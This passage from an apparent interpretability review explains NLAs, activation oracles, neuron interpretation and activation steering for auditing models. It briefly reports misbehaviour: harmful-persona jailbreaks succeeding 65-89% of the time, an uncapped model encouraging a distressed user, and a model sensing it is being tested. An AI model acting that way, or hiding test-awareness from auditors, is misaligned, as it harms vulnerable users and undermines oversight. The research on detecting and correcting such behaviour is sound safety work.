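The researchers used five tests in which they knew some of the information h should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 per cent on classification questions, so it had most of that ability before the reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores don't show that NLAs beat simpler methods.

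Researchers can edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions, rescaled the difference between the two resulting vectors and added it to h. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and often used "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

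Since the edit inserted the word "mouse", it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description at a single token so that it said even numbers were penalized. The edit did not mention odd numbers, but the model gave them more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

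### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such claims against the text and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

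The reconstructor offers a partial check on a description's claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked that way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can guess. If h shows that the text is a tense email about an employee's affair, the verbalizer could infer that this looks like a test even if the original model had not. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to add its own inferences. Researchers have used NLAs in audits to look for unspoken suspicions of this kind, but their tests of whether the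 readings are right were indirect.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its researchers started training some NLAs with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as one about dogs for a baking recipe. If good reconstruction required true descriptions, training should have corrected these, but it only raised the share of plausible descriptions from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. In NLAs with a plausible start, the share fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The researchers say this casts doubt on NLAs if the results hold at larger scale. That is far from certain, since Anthropic's much larger systems became more informative with training. Still, the results suggest that much of the descriptions' plausibility comes from the warm start, which used a language model's guesses.

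### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation vector, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and others introduced the name in December 2025. Oracles are similar to NLAs, but they are trained with supervision, on questions whose answers researchers already know. For instance, a user might tell a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers save an activation vector from the conversation and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model will do in its next reply.

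Oracles are convenient if you know what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer, which makes mistakes harder to spot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by about 10 per cent. When asked why the model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle made up a reason about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training recipe with one narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

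An NLA isn't asked a question, so its description can't be influenced by a question's wording. While investigating why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, the researchers noticed that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The right question would have been hard to think of beforehand, and an oracle asked whether the user seemed Russian might have answered yes even if the model's activations didn't represent that.

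### Do neurons have one job?

Neurons are the most obvious units to interpret, because they are already part of the model. Each MLP neuron computes a value from h and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that value, to the residual stream. The neurons therefore form a dictionary for everything the MLP layers write, with no reconstruction error, but they do not cover the embedding or what attention writes. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

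Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases matter because almost any two things have something in common in hindsight, so a good description also has to predict which new images will activate the neuron.

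In language models, Cammarata argues, neurons acquire several related meanings as they generalize. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives the example of a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Here are the main figures:

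| Model and year | What Cammarata examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are unexplained |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, positive or negative. In many current models, the value can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. A neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative could therefore count as two successes.

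The jump from 1.7 to 70 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because the tools improved and the standard also seems to have changed. With 500 neurons, the newer figure has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines it too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

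Nanda's other objection would apply even if the percentages were right. He argues that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. To take a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. An auditor faces the same difficulty with neurons as with the labels of SAE latents. A neuron with one main function may also have a minor one, and a rare trigger could depend on the minor one. A high percentage of clean neurons would therefore make it easier to map the model in general, but would not rule out a hidden flaw.

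Some experiments also steer models with single neurons. *Neuron Persona Library* describes pushing each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down while asking "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. So changing a single neuron can sometimes change a model's stated identity. This doesn't mean that the neuron normally represents that identity, because a strong push can take h outside its usual range. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a project of about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B, changed neurons directly instead of SAE latents and concluded that a sparse dictionary was helpful but not strictly necessary for limited causal experiments. The evidence from such a short project is weak, but it is consistent with Cammarata's view that neurons belong in the toolkit.

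### Labels, training and compute

| Method | Labelled examples | Preparation | Cost of reading one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | none | gradients from 1,000 prompts | one matrix multiplication and the unembedding |
| NLA | none, but a language model writes summaries for the warm start | training two language models together | about 500 tokens of generated text |
| Activation oracle | questions with known answers | training one language model | one generated answer per question |
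| Neurons | none | interpreting the neurons | almost nothing, as the model has already computed them |

Of the readouts that need no labels, the NLA takes by far the most computation to prepare and run. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for the reinforcement learning alone. At 500 tokens per description, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of much longer transcripts, so they have to choose which parts to read. They also rule out running NLAs on every token while a company trains a new model, though they think probes or SAEs might require little enough computation to do this.

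Interpreting the neurons takes most of the effort. Cammarata used AI tools to help examine the 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but frontier models have millions. He expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron researchers understand limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing. When he published the essay, the technical paper detailing the language-model results had not yet appeared.

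## How a steering vector is built and applied

A reading can't show whether the model acts on the information it finds, so researchers also change h during a run. The simplest change is to add a steering vector, v, to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

The steering coefficient, α, sets how strongly the vector changes the activation, and a negative α reverses the vector's direction. Later layers compute from h' instead of h. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Developers hope to use steering to correct a model's behaviour, and auditors have used it to make models less likely to treat a conversation as a test.

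### Where the vector comes from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds a steering vector from only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers ran both through GPT-2 XL, saved the activation vectors at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors. They then multiplied the difference by α and added it to the first few tokens of a new prompt at the same layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers chose the most compelling of three attempts for examples like this one, so the example shows a possible effect of steering rather than a typical one.

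Subtracting the "Hate" vector matters because the vector for "Love" also contains whatever the model represents about any one-word prompt. When Turner and colleagues used a blank prompt in place of "Hate", the steered model kept insulting the reader.

A single pair still leaves every accidental difference between its two prompts in v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers saved h at the letter and computed

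v = average over all pairs of (h for the behaviour's answer − h for the opposite answer)

Each difference also contains the difference between the letters A and B, but this cancels out if each letter stands for the behaviour equally often.

They tested the vectors on 50 new questions per behaviour. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour changed like this:

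| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes by developers) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that steering worked consistently for every behaviour. The vector seemed to work better on an open-ended question put to the 7B model. With α = 2, the model praised a user's plan to eat only desserts, and with α = −2 it advised against the plan.

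The weights of a linear probe, w, can also serve as v, but a direction that works well for detection can work poorly for steering. In the earlier probe example, the average h was (2, 3) for deceptive replies and (1, 1) for honest ones, and logistic regression gave the first entry 32 times the weight of the second. Adding the difference of means, (1, 2), to the honest average produces the deceptive average. Adding enough of w to reach the same probe score produces about (2.06, 1.03), which barely changes the second entry. If later layers rely on that entry, steering with w will miss much of the effect. This may partly explain why the difference of means steered better on deception, though not on sycophancy, in Bajwa and Poesio's tests.

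The last common choice is the dictionary direction of an SAE latent, d_i. It needs no contrasting prompts if someone has already found a suitable latent. Researchers often combine several of these directions. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) averages the directions of the latents it links to a behaviour. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) calculates how much of each latent to include and decodes the result into one vector. Morise also cites earlier findings that the latents with the clearest meanings are not always the best for steering.

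### Layer, tokens and strength

Most researchers steer in the middle layers. In early layers the model may not have computed the property yet, and in late layers little computation remains for the vector to influence. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. The vectors for refusing and complying answers suddenly separated into two groups at layer 10.

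The best layer also depends on the property. Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Steering at that layer raised the share of texts containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Their vector for conspiracies, a more abstract topic, worked better at layer 23.

Later layers can partly undo a change made at one layer, so some researchers steer at several layers. But each addition changes the input to all later layers, and Saadatinia and colleagues found that simple versions of this approach often steered too strongly and produced bad text.

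The researcher also has to choose which tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues added the vector only at the beginning of the prompt, and attention carried its effect to later tokens. Steering later tokens directly had a stronger effect, but steering the last one reliably made the model's output ungrammatical. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt, including each new token as the model wrote it.

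The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of v and h. Suppose that h has length 50, v has length 5, and the two are at right angles. Setting α to 10 then adds a vector as long as h itself. Layers rescale h' to a standard length before using it, so a larger αv reduces the contribution of the original h. In this example, h contributes about 71% as much as it would without steering.

| α | Length of αv | αv relative to h | Angle between h and h' | Strength of h after rescaling |
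|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 times | 11° | 98% |
| 10 | 50 | equal | 45° | 71% |
| 100 | 500 | 10 times | 84° | 10% |

The last row is plausible. Turner and colleagues' vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2 XL's replies angrier at α = 10, where it was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream vectors it was added to. They estimated that the steering vector then determined about 90 per cent of what the next layer received, yet surprisingly the model could still write sentences.

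The same raw coefficient may be huge for one model and small for another. Morise tried values of α up to 300 on Gemma 2 9B and warns that they can't be compared with the smaller values used for Llama. To make strengths comparable, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) scaled its steering vectors to the average length of h at the layer it changed.

Within one set-up, a larger α usually produces more of the intended behaviour until the text gets worse. Morise saw this when steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask particular kinds of questions, such as those about evidence or alternatives. Panickssery and colleagues limited α to keep the text from getting worse.

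### Ablation and clamping

Adding αv gives every token the same push, whatever h already contains. Ablation removes the direction instead. If v̂ is v rescaled to length one, the amount of it in h is h·v̂, and

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Clamping sets an SAE latent to a chosen value, c, on every token. The latent's current value is z_i, so the edit has to make up the difference:

h' = h + (c − z_i)d_i

In this example, one token has an amount of 1 along a direction and another has 6. For simplicity, we assume the latent's value on each token equals that amount.

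| Operation | Amount of 1 becomes | Amount of 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 times the direction | 4 | 9 |
| Ablating the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping the latent to 5 | 5 | 5 |

Clamping a latent to zero ablates the latent but may leave some of its direction in h. In the five-latent SAE described earlier, h contained 1.4 of latent 4's direction, but the latent's bias reduced its value to 1.2. Ablating the latent therefore leaves 0.2 of the direction in h, which ablating the direction itself would also remove.

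The best-known demonstration of clamping is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value. When they asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered version for a day, and it brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This showed that clamping a latent learned without labels could control a commercial model's behaviour, though at a strength the latent never reaches in ordinary use.

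### When an SAE edit is just a vector

Steering with an SAE seems to require running it on every token. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, show that this is unnecessary if the edit adds fixed amounts to chosen latents. Let δ be the list of those amounts, with zeros for all other latents. We encode h as z, add δ, decode the result, and restore the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

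h' = [W_dec(z + δ) + b_dec] + [h − W_dec z − b_dec]

The decoder only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so W_dec(z + δ) equals W_dec z + W_dec δ. Everything involving z and b_dec then cancels, leaving

h' = h + W_dec δ

The vector W_dec δ doesn't depend on h, so we can calculate it once and discard the SAE. In the five-latent example, adding 2 to latent 1 and 1 to latent 4 adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) = (2, 0.6, −0.8), whatever the token.

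Assogba and colleagues checked this at about 16,000 token positions in each of four models. The results of the two methods differed on average by less than two ten-millionths of the length of h, and the version that ran the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long per token. They found that their SAE-based vectors generally balanced resistance to jailbreaks with usefulness better than mean-difference vectors did. Because both kinds of vector are added to h in the same way, that advantage must come from which latents they chose and how much of each they added.

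Clamping cannot be reduced to adding a fixed vector, because z_i does not cancel. If c = 5, a token with z_i = 1.2 gets 3.8 times d_i, a token with z_i = 0 gets 5 times d_i, and a token with z_i = 7 gets −2 times d_i. These changes all lie along the same line but by different amounts, so clamping requires computing z_i for every token. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this takes one dot product per latent, but with a TopK SAE, z_i also depends on the values of the other latents.

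### What an effect proves

If steering along a direction changes the output, the direction can influence behaviour, but the experiment needs a control because any large change to h might affect the output. Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at α = 1. The random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on what the text was about. Random vectors ten times as long changed the text noticeably but left it coherent.

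To test whether the anger vector simply inserted the word "Anger", they added the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20. The text became barely angrier, so the effect depended on what the first 20 layers had computed from the words.

Researchers have since found directions that influence many behaviours. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction strongly affects whether chat models refuse requests.

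Adding a steering vector can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Imagine a model that answers "yes" whenever the sum of two entries of the residual stream vector h is positive. On ordinary text, nothing in the model writes to the second entry, so it is always zero and the first entry determines every answer. If the two entries are (−2, 0), the answer is "no". Adding (0, 5) gives (−2, 5) and changes the answer to "yes", because the later layers still respond to the second entry.

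Like a probe, a steering vector may pick up a correlate such as role-play. A large α can also move h outside its usual range. Turner and colleagues claim causality only in the contexts they examined.

Ablation on ordinary text helps because it removes only what is already there. In the imaginary model, ablating the second entry would change nothing, correctly suggesting that the model doesn't use it. But ablation can miss a direction the model uses if another part of the model does the same job. Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens was more convincing than adding a large vector, because the swap used only amounts already in h and led to an answer the researchers could predict.

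### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The debate about an April 2026 Anthropic study shows what steering can add to a reading. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), they found that similar emotions had similar directions, which differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were. The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering with these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

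To show that the directions represented emotions rather than emotion words, the researchers used stories that a model had written without naming the emotion. In their story for "desperate", a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife has left him. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that such stories still contain many words that often occur near "desperate". It tested this with static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a text was enough to identify emotions, even on new topics and when the text didn't name them. The original stories were not public, so this tested the procedure rather than Claude's responses to the same stories.

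The objection weakens the evidence from reading the residual stream, because averaging word vectors could produce similar results without interpreting the sentence. It doesn't explain the steering results, since averaged word vectors can't show what Claude would do after a change to its residual stream.

The steering results are also limited evidence for "functional emotions", a term the researchers used without claiming that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the representations influence Claude's output. But emotions in animals and people also change attention, decision speed and motivation, and the paper finds no comparable reorganization in Claude. An auditor who only wants to know whether a direction for desperation makes misbehaviour more likely doesn't need to settle this dispute.

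### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the search for directions that affect a model's character. Their method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vector as the difference between the average activations of responses with the trait and responses without it. The researchers compute this vector at each layer and keep the one with the strongest steering effect.

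Researchers can measure how much of a persona vector is in h to see whether further training has changed the model's character, or subtract the vector during a run to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues also steered during training, but there they added the vector for the unwanted trait instead of subtracting it.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose a model has 1 unit of sycophancy along the persona vector, and a new set of training examples would fit best at 4 units. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to supply the missing 3. If researchers instead add 3 units of the vector throughout training, the activations are already at 4, so training doesn't push the weights to increase sycophancy. The model can still learn other things from the data. When the researchers stop adding the vector after training, sycophancy returns to 1 unit. The method requires a vector for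 the trait in advance, so it can't prevent a change that nobody expected.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues extended this approach from single traits to whole characters. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. They used a language model to remove responses that were not in character, then averaged h over the tokens of the remaining responses to get a vector for the role.

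They also collected responses from each model's default character, the helpful AI Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the average vector for these responses minus the average vector for the fully played roles. This axis closely matched the direction in which the roles differed most. Roles like reviewer and consultant were at the Assistant end, and fantastical characters were at the opposite end.

The researchers tested the axis by steering along it. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was normally that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. In another test, they used 1,100 prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona and then asked a harmful question. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Steering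 towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusals.

Ordinary conversations could also move a model along the axis. The researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. Distance from the Assistant end was moderately correlated with giving harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52), but the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though the two were about equally far away.

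Constant steering would push the model even when it was behaving normally, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Despite its name, the cap they used is a minimum. If the amount of the Assistant direction in h is below a threshold, τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h alone:

h' = h + max(τ − h·v̂, 0)v̂

With τ = 4, an amount of 1 rises to 4, and an amount of 6 stays at 6. Like clamping, this requires measuring the amount at every token, but it doesn't need an SAE.

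Capping a single layer had no useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the amounts in the responses they collected, which they report was close to the Assistant's average. Capping with these settings reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly using results on these same measures, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

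They also replayed some troubling conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind. The uncapped model encouraged them. Given the same messages, the capped model recognized signs of serious distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. These are individual cases, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used a chain of thought.

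*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. The study measured how far the model's normal state in each language was above or below the English threshold. In languages where it was below, the cap would change the model's replies even if the model had not drifted from its usual character.

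## How reliably steering works and what else it changes

A strong enough steering vector almost always changes what a model writes, but it may not produce the intended change, and it usually produces others as well. The same vector can strengthen a behaviour on one input and weaken it on another, and steering a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at mathematics. In most comparisons, asking for the behaviour in the prompt has worked better than steering.

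### Why one vector moves many readings

Suppose that v and another direction, u, both have length one and meet at an angle θ. After steering, the amount of u in the activation vector is

(h + αv)·u = h·u + α cos θ

If α = 20 and the cosine between v and u is 0.1, adding αv raises the amount of u by 2. If v represents formal language and u represents legal topics, later layers receive a vector that partly resembles one from a legal text.

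If models store features in superposition, some overlap is unavoidable. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, at which the same α causes a shift of about 0.4. Many of these small shifts do no harm, because a neuron with a negative bias stays near zero until its input passes a threshold. But doubling α doubles every shift, which pushes more neurons past their thresholds. A large α can also move h outside its usual range, where the output of later layers is hard to predict.

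Later layers may also undo part of the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which later layers compensated when researchers ablated an earlier one, and another in which contrastive steering vectors became less effective as models got larger.

### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE latents for Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 training examples, half containing the concept. The steered model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its reply. For prompting, a language model wrote a request to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.

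A language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a reply that fully expresses the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. For the steering methods, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

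They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
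| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing SAE latents with the training examples greatly improved detection but not steering. The detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the score for difference of means hardly improved. A better model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering with a fixed vector. With every steering method, replies became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased.

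The SAE results depend partly on the latents' labels. Language models wrote these labels, which often described particular words rather than broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the latent gets a low score for not producing something it never represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled latents with a supervised method and got close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. So the low SAE scores were largely due to difficulty finding and labelling the right latents. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

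Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and sometimes closed it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains its interventions to imitate how a prompt changes a model's activations. Its best version, A-PSR, beat prompting on AxBench at layer 20 of both Gemma models, although its replies on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting was still best on AxBench, but its own method beat prompting on the TruthfulQA, BIG5 and Emotion benchmarks. Prompting may have an advantage on AxBench because it is easier to prompt a model to mention a topic than to stop repeating a common misconception.

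AxBench measures only relevance and fluency as side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. No activation method, including A-PSR, expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. However, the strength of steering is adjustable, so a researcher can push a concept further than a prompt does if the side effects are acceptable. When the prompts were in other languages, the intended effect often remained but the side effects tended to get worse.

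### The same vector on different inputs

A steering vector can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested for this on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They built vectors by Panickssery and colleagues' method. Then, at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour. They fitted a straight line to each input's results and called its slope the input's steerability.

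If 60 of 100 questions have a slope of 3 and the other 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 1.4, so the vector appears to work even though it pushes the model the wrong way on those 40. Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative slopes for every behaviour, and these made up almost half of the inputs in several datasets. Steering barely changed some behaviours on a typical input.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Even with the letters balanced in the training data, the model could be easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and the self-awareness vector worked better when the self-aware answer was A. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

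Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Vectors usually still worked when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) followed up these results and found that vectors generalized best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This makes them less useful to a developer who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

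### Clear latents are not always useful ones

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with clearer latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench's.

They then compared the SAEs in pairs and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Ignoring ties, it did in about 65 per cent of pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's rank coefficient of 0.298 (1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0 means they are unrelated). The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active latents.

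Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents had little influence on the output, so they increased each latent's value and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that had the largest effects improved the average score by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, the relationship between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

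A latent can have a good description and still steer badly. The description covers the text on which the latent is active, which depends on the encoder. Steering uses the latent's dictionary direction, and its effect depends on how later layers process it. Someone who wants to steer with a latent therefore has to test its effect on the output as well as its label.

### Detecting a medical emergency without correcting the answer

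The difference matters more when a model makes a dangerous mistake that its activations seem to reveal. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. In its written replies, Qwen 2.5 7B recognized only 65 of the 144 hazards, yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

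The researchers tried to use this information to correct the replies. For Qwen, they clamped 20 SAE latents associated with hazards. In a separate method, they added a steering vector equal to the average h for hazards the model caught minus the average h for those it missed. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through thousands of named concepts that a user can change.

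| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the steering vector at high strength gave a clear benefit, and it still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers didn't run a random-direction control at α = 10. At α = 5, a random direction did more harm than good, while the steering vector helped.

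Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour, but this figure is too large. They subtracted the share of hazards detected, 45 per cent, from an AUC of 98 per cent, which is a different kind of measure. The 45 per cent also came from a keyword search of the replies, and a better search raised it to 73 per cent.

The probe's score may also partly reflect who wrote the cases. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only whether a doctor had written the text would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC of 0.982 requires more information than authorship, but it probably overstates how well the probe detects danger.

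The complete failure of the SAE latents is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they trained the SAE on only about 63,000 tokens, and its activations were barely sparse, with an average of 1,455 latents active per token. The latents may have been poor, or the change may have been too small to matter.

Despite these problems, the study is a useful warning that being able to detect an error doesn't guarantee being able to fix it. The model may not use the information that the probe finds, or may use it together with other information that one vector doesn't change. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person, which needs no steering. The probes in Gemini and Claude already work in a similar way.

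### The price of stronger refusals

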